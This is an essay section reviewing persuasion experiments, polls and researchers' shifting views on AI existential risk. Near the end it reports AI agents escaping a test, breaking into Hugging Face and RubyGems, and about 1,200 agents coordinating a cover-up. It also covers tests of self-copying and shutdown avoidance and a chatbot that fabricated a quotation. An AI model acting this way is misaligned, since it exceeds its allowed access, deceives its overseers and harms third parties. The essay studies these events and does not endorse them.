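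The project did produce a written record of how far each person thought particular evidence should move them, which most debates about AI risk lack. The median skeptic said that the METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold. If the finding comes and the skeptics stay at 0.1%, they will be resisting the evidence by their own standard. The median concerned participant said that the absence of such a finding by the end of 2030 would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23%. That prediction can be checked too, but a change that small will be hard to distinguish from the effect of seven years of other news.

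## Experiments that tried to persuade people about AI risk

Eight weeks of debate barely changed the views of 22 people who already knew the arguments about AI risk. Most experiments are much shorter and involve people who know less. Participants read an essay or watch a video, and researchers compare their answers before and after, or with those of people who saw something else.

A message persuades people if it changes their opinion, mobilizes them if it leads them to act, and informs them if it makes their beliefs more accurate. These outcomes don't always occur together. A false rumor that an AI system had killed a hundred people would persuade many listeners and might mobilize some, but it would make their beliefs less accurate.

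### How answers can change when minds don't

When people read an essay on the dangers of AI and are then asked how much AI worries them, they can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Some will choose a higher number out of politeness, which is called a demand effect. Adding a comparison group that reads about another subject doesn't solve the problem, because that group feels no pressure to choose a high number. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking again weeks later, having someone unconnected with the essay ask, or observing what people do.

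Self-selection is a separate problem. People who go to a talk about extinction may be easier to convince than people who don't, so the talk's effect on its audience is a poor guide to its effect on the public. Selection can also happen during a study, if readers who find an essay ridiculous close the page and only the more sympathetic ones answer the final questions.

### Essays, articles and videos

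In 2016 Scott Alexander asked roughly 3,000 readers of his blog to each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four made the case for worrying about AI. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that average concern about AI risk rose by about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. People who had read an AI essay were significantly more concerned than the placebo group, and about two thirds of the rise remained a month later. No AI essay was reliably more persuasive than the others.

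The essays made readers slightly more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that it would then defeat humanity (6.8 to 7.1). They had less effect on whether readers expected human-level AI before 2100 (5.7 to 5.9).

To guard against demand effects, Alexander surveyed only half the participants before the essay, so the rest had no earlier answer to raise. The two halves responded similarly. But a commenter pointed out that readers who like an author can give a polite answer even if they haven't seen the question before. Most of the participants were fans of Alexander's writing, and he had written one of the essays. The follow-up a month later is some reassurance, since politeness should have faded by then, but only 2,347 people took it, compared with 3,627 for the first survey.

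The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, found a larger effect. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its study of 500 American and Dutch adults, who each saw one of ten news articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it up the list. Videos worked better than articles.

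The study had no comparison group and no follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the rise was due to politeness or how long it lasted. It is also unclear why some items worked better than others. One commenter credited the success of a CNN video to Stephen Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had not been especially persuasive.

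*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether wording affects people's views of AI. The researchers gave 718 Americans neutral texts that described AI in more or less human terms, and found that the wording made little difference. To check that a text could change people's views at all, they gave another 97 people seven or eight pages of warnings, including excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks and a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton. The table gives average ratings on five-point scales.

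| | Before the warning | After the warning | Change | Change after neutral texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| People may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

The first two changes are clear evidence that the warning affected people. The third, an apparent drop in worry about losing control, is harder to interpret because the researchers asked different questions before and after. One of the earlier statements was that people may become too reliant on AI, while one of the later ones was that people may be unable to turn it off. The later statements are harder to agree with, so agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read the warning. The warning therefore probably increased their worry about losing control,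 although Hou and colleagues tested only the before-and-after change and found it inconclusive. They didn't ask for a probability of extinction or check whether the effects lasted.

### A paragraph, a counterargument and a dummy

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried much shorter texts in four informal polls of about 570 Americans, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

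The main poll had 500 participants, and their average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Arguments for AI risk wouldn't normally make people less worried, so much of this movement was probably noise. If noise raises and lowers estimates equally often, the arguments raised the estimates of only about one person in 20.

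Estimates had fallen in the first poll, where 21 of the 40 participants lowered theirs and only seven raised them, though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument, and when they removed these in later polls, estimates rose overall. The first sample was small, but the result suggests that a brief case for AI risk may lose its effect, or even backfire, when readers also see brief counterarguments.

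One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The poll presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. As expected, it ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. Either many of them weren't reading closely, or they were rating something other than whether the argument supported its conclusion. Grace and Young also found that people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice.

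These polls were quick, and AI Impacts warns that nobody analyzed them carefully. They are mainly useful for showing how little it takes to change people's answers. A study without a dummy argument would not have shown that people could call an irrelevant paragraph compelling.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

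About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two adjacent ones, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a change from 59% to 61% would also be recorded as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

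| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) Newcomers moved the most, as Bayes' rule predicts. The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates didn't stay the same merely because they were already near the top of the scale. But only ten people called themselves experts, and the fall comes from two people.

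In Alexander's experiment, by contrast, people who knew only a little about AI risk became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the overall increase of 0.5 points. The evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade is therefore suggestive at best.

The Harvard study had no comparison group, and its participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. The survey was anonymous, but they answered it just after listening to one of the book's authors, who wanted them to be worried. Many people answered only one of the surveys. If the 40 who took only the first had kept their original views, the average rise among everyone who started would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including social pressure. They also asked people to assume that AI companies would face little interference,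 so a high answer partly reflects what people expected to happen if nobody intervenes.

### What gets people to act

Campaigners may care more about whether people act than about whether their estimates of the risk rise. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

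This experiment tested preference, because participants had to choose the most and least compelling of four messages each time. They had to do so even if they were ready to act on all four or would never sign anything. The result shows that other messages appeal to more people than warnings about extinction do, but it can't show that those warnings fail to mobilize people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower a whole theme's result, as happened with mental health.

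The most compelling message may still not lead people to write to Congress. In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Someone worried about chatbots and children may sign a petition for age limits, which would do nothing to stop a superintelligent system. The researchers hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to broader measures, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, but they concede that it might lead only to parental controls.

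Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans that measured both opinions and intentions, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. Participants read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about ways to reduce it, or a mixture of the two, or were in a control group. The frightening article most increased people's ratings of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

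All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well because it made regulation seem more likely to work, which fits Kim Witte's model of when frightening messages lead to action. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months.

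This is one of the stronger studies because it used random assignment and a control group. But it used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also warns that the analysis tested too many things without firm predictions. The study measured what people said they would do, not what they did. A better test of mobilization would be to show each person one message, offer them a real petition, and count the signatures.

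### Conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs

Conversations with AI systems about conspiracy theories have changed people's minds much more. In a 2024 study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, talking to a chatbot that argued against it weakened their belief by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months and was smaller but still present among people who called the belief central to their worldview, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true.

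In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their two experiments, 2,193 people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average rating beforehand was about 81.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
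| People told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| A single message written for that person | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. A single message still produced about 79% of the effect, so the back-and-forth was not essential. Who delivers the facts doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, and found no significant difference.

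The version without facts is also a check on demand effects, where people give the answer they think is expected. That chatbot still told people their theory was false, so they could easily guess the expected answer, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. Politeness can therefore hardly explain more than about a third of the effect in the standard conversation. None of the studies on AI risk has such a check, though Grace and Young's dummy argument comes close.

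A chatbot would probably be less successful with AI risk. To someone who thinks the moon landing was fake, the chatbot could present existing evidence that nearly all experts accept. Existential risk is a forecast on which experts disagree enormously, so a chatbot would have fewer decisive facts to offer either side. Results on other subjects are also weaker. Boissin and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 10 points, but belief in other claims that most experts reject by only 5.

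In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people argued an assigned side of a political or social question against a person or an AI model. They mostly ended up closer to the side they had been told to defend, except when the AI model was given facts such as their age and politics and could adapt its arguments. Having a side to defend probably made these people harder to persuade than someone just asking a chatbot questions.

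There seems to be no randomized trial of conversations with an AI about existential risk from AI. The closest thing is a chatbot meant to convince people that AI might kill everyone, which *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) announced. By then, 24 people had rated how much it had changed their minds, and the median was 5 on a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 10. This is very weak evidence, because most users may not have rated it, and one of those who gave it zero already agreed with it.

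A commenter who tried the chatbot found that it had made up a statistic and a quotation from a real paper. MikhailSamin replied that the site warned users about false links and that the chatbot had also said that most researchers don't expect catastrophe. Another commenter asked whether the same method would work for a false belief, such as the belief that vaccines are dangerous. MikhailSamin answered that the method depended on being right, but he also said he was keeping the chatbot's instructions private in case someone adapted them to argue for anything.

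### How far people move

Participants in three of the studies on AI risk gave a probability, so we can roughly compare the results using Bayes' rule. The last column shows the likelihood ratio that would produce the change if each group's average were one person's estimate.

| Study | Average before | Average after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, articles and videos | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
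| AI Impacts, short arguments | about 24% | about 25% | 1.1 |
| Kestin and Soares, public event | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |

Together, the studies suggest that a case for AI risk raises people's average estimate of the risk by about 1 to 7 percentage points straight after they read, watch or hear it. When people rated their views on a scale instead, their ratings changed by up to about a tenth of the scale. The results of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines fall within that range, while the views of the AI experts in Field's reading test changed too little to measure. These figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because demand effects would inflate nearly all of them and the two largest changes in probability come from studies without a comparison group.

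Less is known about how long the change lasts. Alexander's follow-up suggests that a shift of about a third of a point on a ten-point scale remains after a month, at least among his readers. Nobody has measured what happens when people hear the case many times from different sources, as they would during a long public debate.

Roughly two thirds of the participants in Grace and Young's main poll and three fifths of those at Harvard gave the same answer twice, which an average doesn't show. Some had heard the arguments before and others may have found them weak, so they weren't necessarily resisting.

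### Does a persuasive message leave people better informed?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people across 707 political issues, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

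The conspiracy studies show that persuasion can make people's beliefs more accurate when the persuader is right. But nobody can check whether a person who raised their estimate of existential risk from 20% to 30% moved closer to the truth. Researchers can only measure accuracy indirectly, for example by testing whether people know what AI researchers think or can explain the best argument on each side. None of the experiments on AI risk described here reported such a test.

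Kestin and Soares asked how confident people were in their estimates. Confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. They interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had really changed their minds. That may be right, but hearing a fluent speaker may also make people feel they understand a subject better than they do, so a newcomer who becomes much surer about a disputed question in an hour may not be better informed.

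Grace and Young's reversal raises a similar doubt. If an argument makes people more worried on its own but less worried when it comes with a reply, the direction of the change depends on whether the writer includes the reply. People who have seen both sides know more, whether they become more or less worried.

In those polls, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. It told people that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. But participants' own estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and a commenter suggested that many had lowered theirs toward the experts' figure. If so, the argument failed to raise estimates because people learned from it that experts were less worried than they had thought. A campaign that kept only its most persuasive messages would drop this one, and its audience would go on overestimating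 how worried experts are.

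## How events have shifted opinion

Events can give people evidence about AI risk that nobody had before, whereas essays mostly repeat old arguments. Since late 2022, the public has watched AI improve very quickly and heard some of its inventors warn that it could kill everyone. If experience changes minds where argument doesn't, opinion should have shifted since then.

A poll can show whether an event shifted opinion only if it repeats its own question, and Our World in Data notes that such polls about AI are rare. In September and October 2026, three differently worded polls asked Americans about extinction or something close to it. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Politico poll that SmarterArticles describes, 63% saw at least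 a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Opinion can't have swung by 40 points in a few weeks, so most of the spread must come from the wording.

### The American public since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will end the human race, and has repeated the question since. YouGov (2025) also tracks whether people expect AI to affect society negatively. Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good.

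| Answer | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% (Nov. 2021), 38% (Dec. 2022) | 52% (summer) | 51% (Aug.) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46% (April), 43% (Nov.) | 36% (Nov.–Dec.) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | – | 34% (Dec.) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
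| More harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |

Pew's December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the following summer the figure was 14 points higher, and it has barely moved since. Nearly all of the rise from 37% to 52% happened in those few months, though SmarterArticles describes it as steady. In Britain, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival also jumped, by 10 points in 2023 after six years of tracking, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

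American concern about extinction then fell, even though AI was improving a great deal. It was still 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated its question that November, but 36% a year later, in a survey that MarketingProfs reports. Concern about harm, as measured by Gallup, also dipped and then recovered.

One possible reason is that people got used to chatbots and found them harmless. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26% of all Americans. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it, and familiarity doesn't always go with less concern. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all Americans.

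A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* also points out that YouGov's wording can be read in two ways. A person who thinks extinction would be terrible but very unlikely could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned". This makes any single figure hard to interpret, but it matters less for the trend as long as people read the question the same way each time.

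### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and asked many of the same questions again in October 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
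| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 69% | 70% |

Researchers brought two forecasts of AI's abilities forward by 13 and 48 years, but their median estimates of the danger stayed the same. This makes sense if most of them already expected machines with these abilities eventually and thought the date made little difference to whether people could control them.

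The 2022 and 2023 surveys are not fully comparable, because the 738 respondents in 2022 had published at two conferences, while the 2,778 in 2023 came from six venues. The median could also have stayed at 5% while many individuals changed their answers, especially if people give 5% when they are unsure. The share wanting more priority for safety research was 49% in 2016 and had risen well above that by the 2022 survey, so researchers' attitudes had changed a good deal before ChatGPT.

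### What moved Hinton and Bengio

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He gave his reasons to *MIT Technology Review* the same week. Large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but seem to contain much more knowledge than any one person has, so he thought their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also each learn something different and share it almost instantly, which people can't do.

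Both reasons concern the third step of the usual argument for existential risk, that AI may far exceed human abilities, and not what an AI system would want. Hinton seems to have found the rest of the argument believable once he accepted that AI might reach that level soon.

Yoshua Bengio's account is similar. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. In an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, he went further than Hinton in trying to explain why neither of them had worried earlier. He cited the blow to a researcher's ego, but also suspected that he hadn't wanted to think about the danger much, and that others probably hadn't either. He has also said that thinking about his grandson's future helped change his mind.

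Few people in this debate have admitted to avoiding a question, and his admission is more credible because it doesn't flatter him. But he is relying on memory, and people who change their minds may look for a failing to explain their earlier view. The avoidance could also have an ordinary explanation, since someone who sincerely believes that human-level AI is a century away has little reason to study its dangers, whatever they would like to be true. Love for a grandson could also bias a person, leading them to overestimate a danger as easily as pride in their work could lead them to underestimate it.

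### Becoming less worried

Bengio later partly regained his optimism, telling *Fortune* in January 2026 that it had risen by a big margin over the past year. He had founded a nonprofit called LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that makes predictions without having goals of its own, and he had become confident that people could build systems without hidden aims.

Jan Leike, who gave a range of 10% to 90% for the risk in 2023, also became more hopeful. He left OpenAI in 2024, complaining publicly that it had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. In January 2026 he published an essay, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*, arguing that researchers were getting better at measuring and reducing misbehavior in AI models.

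Bengio and Leike changed their minds because of progress in safety research, while Hinton and Bengio had become worried in 2023 because of progress in AI's abilities. All of these changes could be reasonable responses to evidence. Bengio was praising his own project and Leike's employer sells AI, but using those facts to dismiss their views is no better an argument than saying that Hinton enjoys the attention. Neither Bengio nor Leike said the danger had passed, and both spoke before the incidents of summer 2026.

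### The warnings of September 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar break-ins by their own agents, as Futrelle recounts. In late August, outside investigators reported that the Hugging Face incident was much larger than anyone had realized. About 1,200 agents had coordinated the break-in and then tried to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and worried that future groups of agents would hide their tracks better.

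On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed the next day that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. According to SmarterArticles, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's assessment was much gloomier than the one Leike had given at the same company eight months earlier.

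Newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered the story, and by September 12 Vox was calling it the week "the AI freakout went mainstream". Coxon told the BBC that his worst case was two years away. Prospect reports that Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

Politicians disagreed about how to respond. President Trump said on September 11 that he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing the AI race, and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who agree on very little, both headlined a Washington event about the dangers of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. AI companies reached a self-regulation agreement at the White House, but it includes no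 consequences for a company that ignores it, and Congress had passed no legislation in response by early October.

### Skeptical readings of the same events

Prospect's essay describes the alarm over a junior researcher's resignation as odd, since philosophers and scientists had been making the same claims for years. This is a fair point under Bayes' rule, because anyone who already knew that many AI researchers fear extinction learned very little from hearing that one more did. People who had assumed such warnings came only from outsiders had more reason to change their minds.

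The essay then attributes the episode to industry myth-making. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender complaining that reporters treat people in the industry as the experts and ignore its critics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the *Guardian* that *Terminator* scenarios are a distraction.

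The incidents are hard to explain as myth-making, though myth-making might explain why AI companies' warnings get so much attention. Outside researchers uncovered an attack on RubyGems, a widely used repository of software code, and OpenAI confirmed only later that its agents were responsible. A company that wanted publicity would be unlikely to wait for someone else to find out.

The incidents were more plausibly software failures. OpenAI called its agents' actions in the RubyGems case "benign". On this reading, the agents were trying to complete a task, had more access than they should have, and used it. Programs have done damage their makers didn't intend since at least 1988, when a student's self-copying program disabled thousands of machines, and nobody concluded that the program was seeking power.

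However, the usual argument for existential risk doesn't require an AI system to seek power for its own sake, so someone can accept it and still call the incidents software failures. The disagreement is over whether engineers will fix such failures as they have fixed others, or whether the failures will become harder to notice and correct as AI becomes more capable.

### Did the public change its mind?

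SmarterArticles writes that the September week shifted public opinion, but it cites only the Politico poll and does not compare it with an earlier one. Results from questions that pollsters had asked before suggest otherwise.

- The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on September 20, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports, so the rise could easily be chance.
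- In Quinnipiac's poll of late September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.
- In early October, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. That was roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

The October poll is the most useful of these because it asked about the danger that Coxon and Hubinger had described. It also surveyed 3,526 registered voters, enough to detect a substantial change. For example, opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57%, according to *對AI疑慮升高*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But four weeks after the resignation, there was no clear rise in fear for humanity's future, so the question of whether such a rise lasted doesn't arise.

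Some people may still have changed their minds. The earlier reading was more than a year old, so concern might have fallen and then recovered. A person who thought in 2025 that AI could endanger humanity, and now thinks it probably will, would have given the same answer both times. YouGov also found a large rise since 2023 in the share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity, but none among conservatives, so the public may have divided instead of moving together. That comparison covers three years, though, so it can't show how much of the change came in September.

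Comparing polls with different samples or questions can produce a misleading trend. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilization. That figure and the 62% from October 2026 don't show that opinion held steady for three years, because the first covers all adults and the second covers voters answering a different question.

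### Why a jump in a poll doesn't reveal its cause

The share of Americans who thought AI was bad for society rose by three points in September. Even if it had risen by ten, Coxon's resignation would be only one of several possible causes. The investigators' report on the Hugging Face incident had come out shortly before the resignation, the heads of several AI companies endorsed a slowdown shortly after it, and candidates were arguing about data centers in an election campaign. Gallup's figure had also already gone from 31% to 39% before the autumn, so concern could have been growing anyway.

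The timing of a poll can also create an apparent trend. Pollsters often write new questions because something alarming is in the news, so the first answers may be unusually worried, which would make later ones look like a decline in concern. YouGov's 46% in April 2023 came 12 days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, and nobody knows what the figure would have been a month before.

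The order of events can at least rule out some causes. On September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The resignation can't have prompted the bill, though it may have drawn more attention to the bill.

A survey that was already under way when the news broke would be a better test. Researchers could compare people who answered on September 6 and 7 with similar people who answered the same questions on September 10 and 11. A question about an unrelated danger, such as nuclear war, would show whether people had become gloomier in general. Interviewing the same people again in November would show whether the change lasted. Even this design couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from the effect of Hubinger's estimate a day later.

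### The 2023 cruxes three years on

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate said in advance what would change their minds. The best shared crux was whether METR would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. In early 2023 METR, then under a different name, tested GPT-4 and found it ineffective at such tasks.

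The outside report that METR published on the Hugging Face incident comes closer to that finding than the skeptics probably expected by 2026. The agents acted against their developer's wishes, worked together on a large scale and tried to hide it. But the crux requires concluding that models can do three particular things, and a break-in followed by a cover-up doesn't establish all three. The question therefore still seems open. The more alarming question, about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, is also open.

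A skeptic could reasonably treat the incident as partial evidence. If they give it a likelihood ratio of 3, instead of the roughly 10 they assigned to the full finding, their estimate should rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. The incident disproves the view that AI systems would never work against their developers, but skeptics who thought people would catch and stop such systems can point out that people did, though only after the damage was done. Cotra answers that the next group of agents may be better at hiding.

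There seems to be no public record of whether the 11 skeptics have changed their estimates. The institute's separate forecasting panel raised its expectations of AI's impact before the incidents, so that increase can't show how skeptics reacted to them. The institute could check for changes by sending the 22 participants their old answers and asking for new ones. The cruxes about whether superforecasters and alignment researchers will change their minds by 2030 will also need new forecasts.
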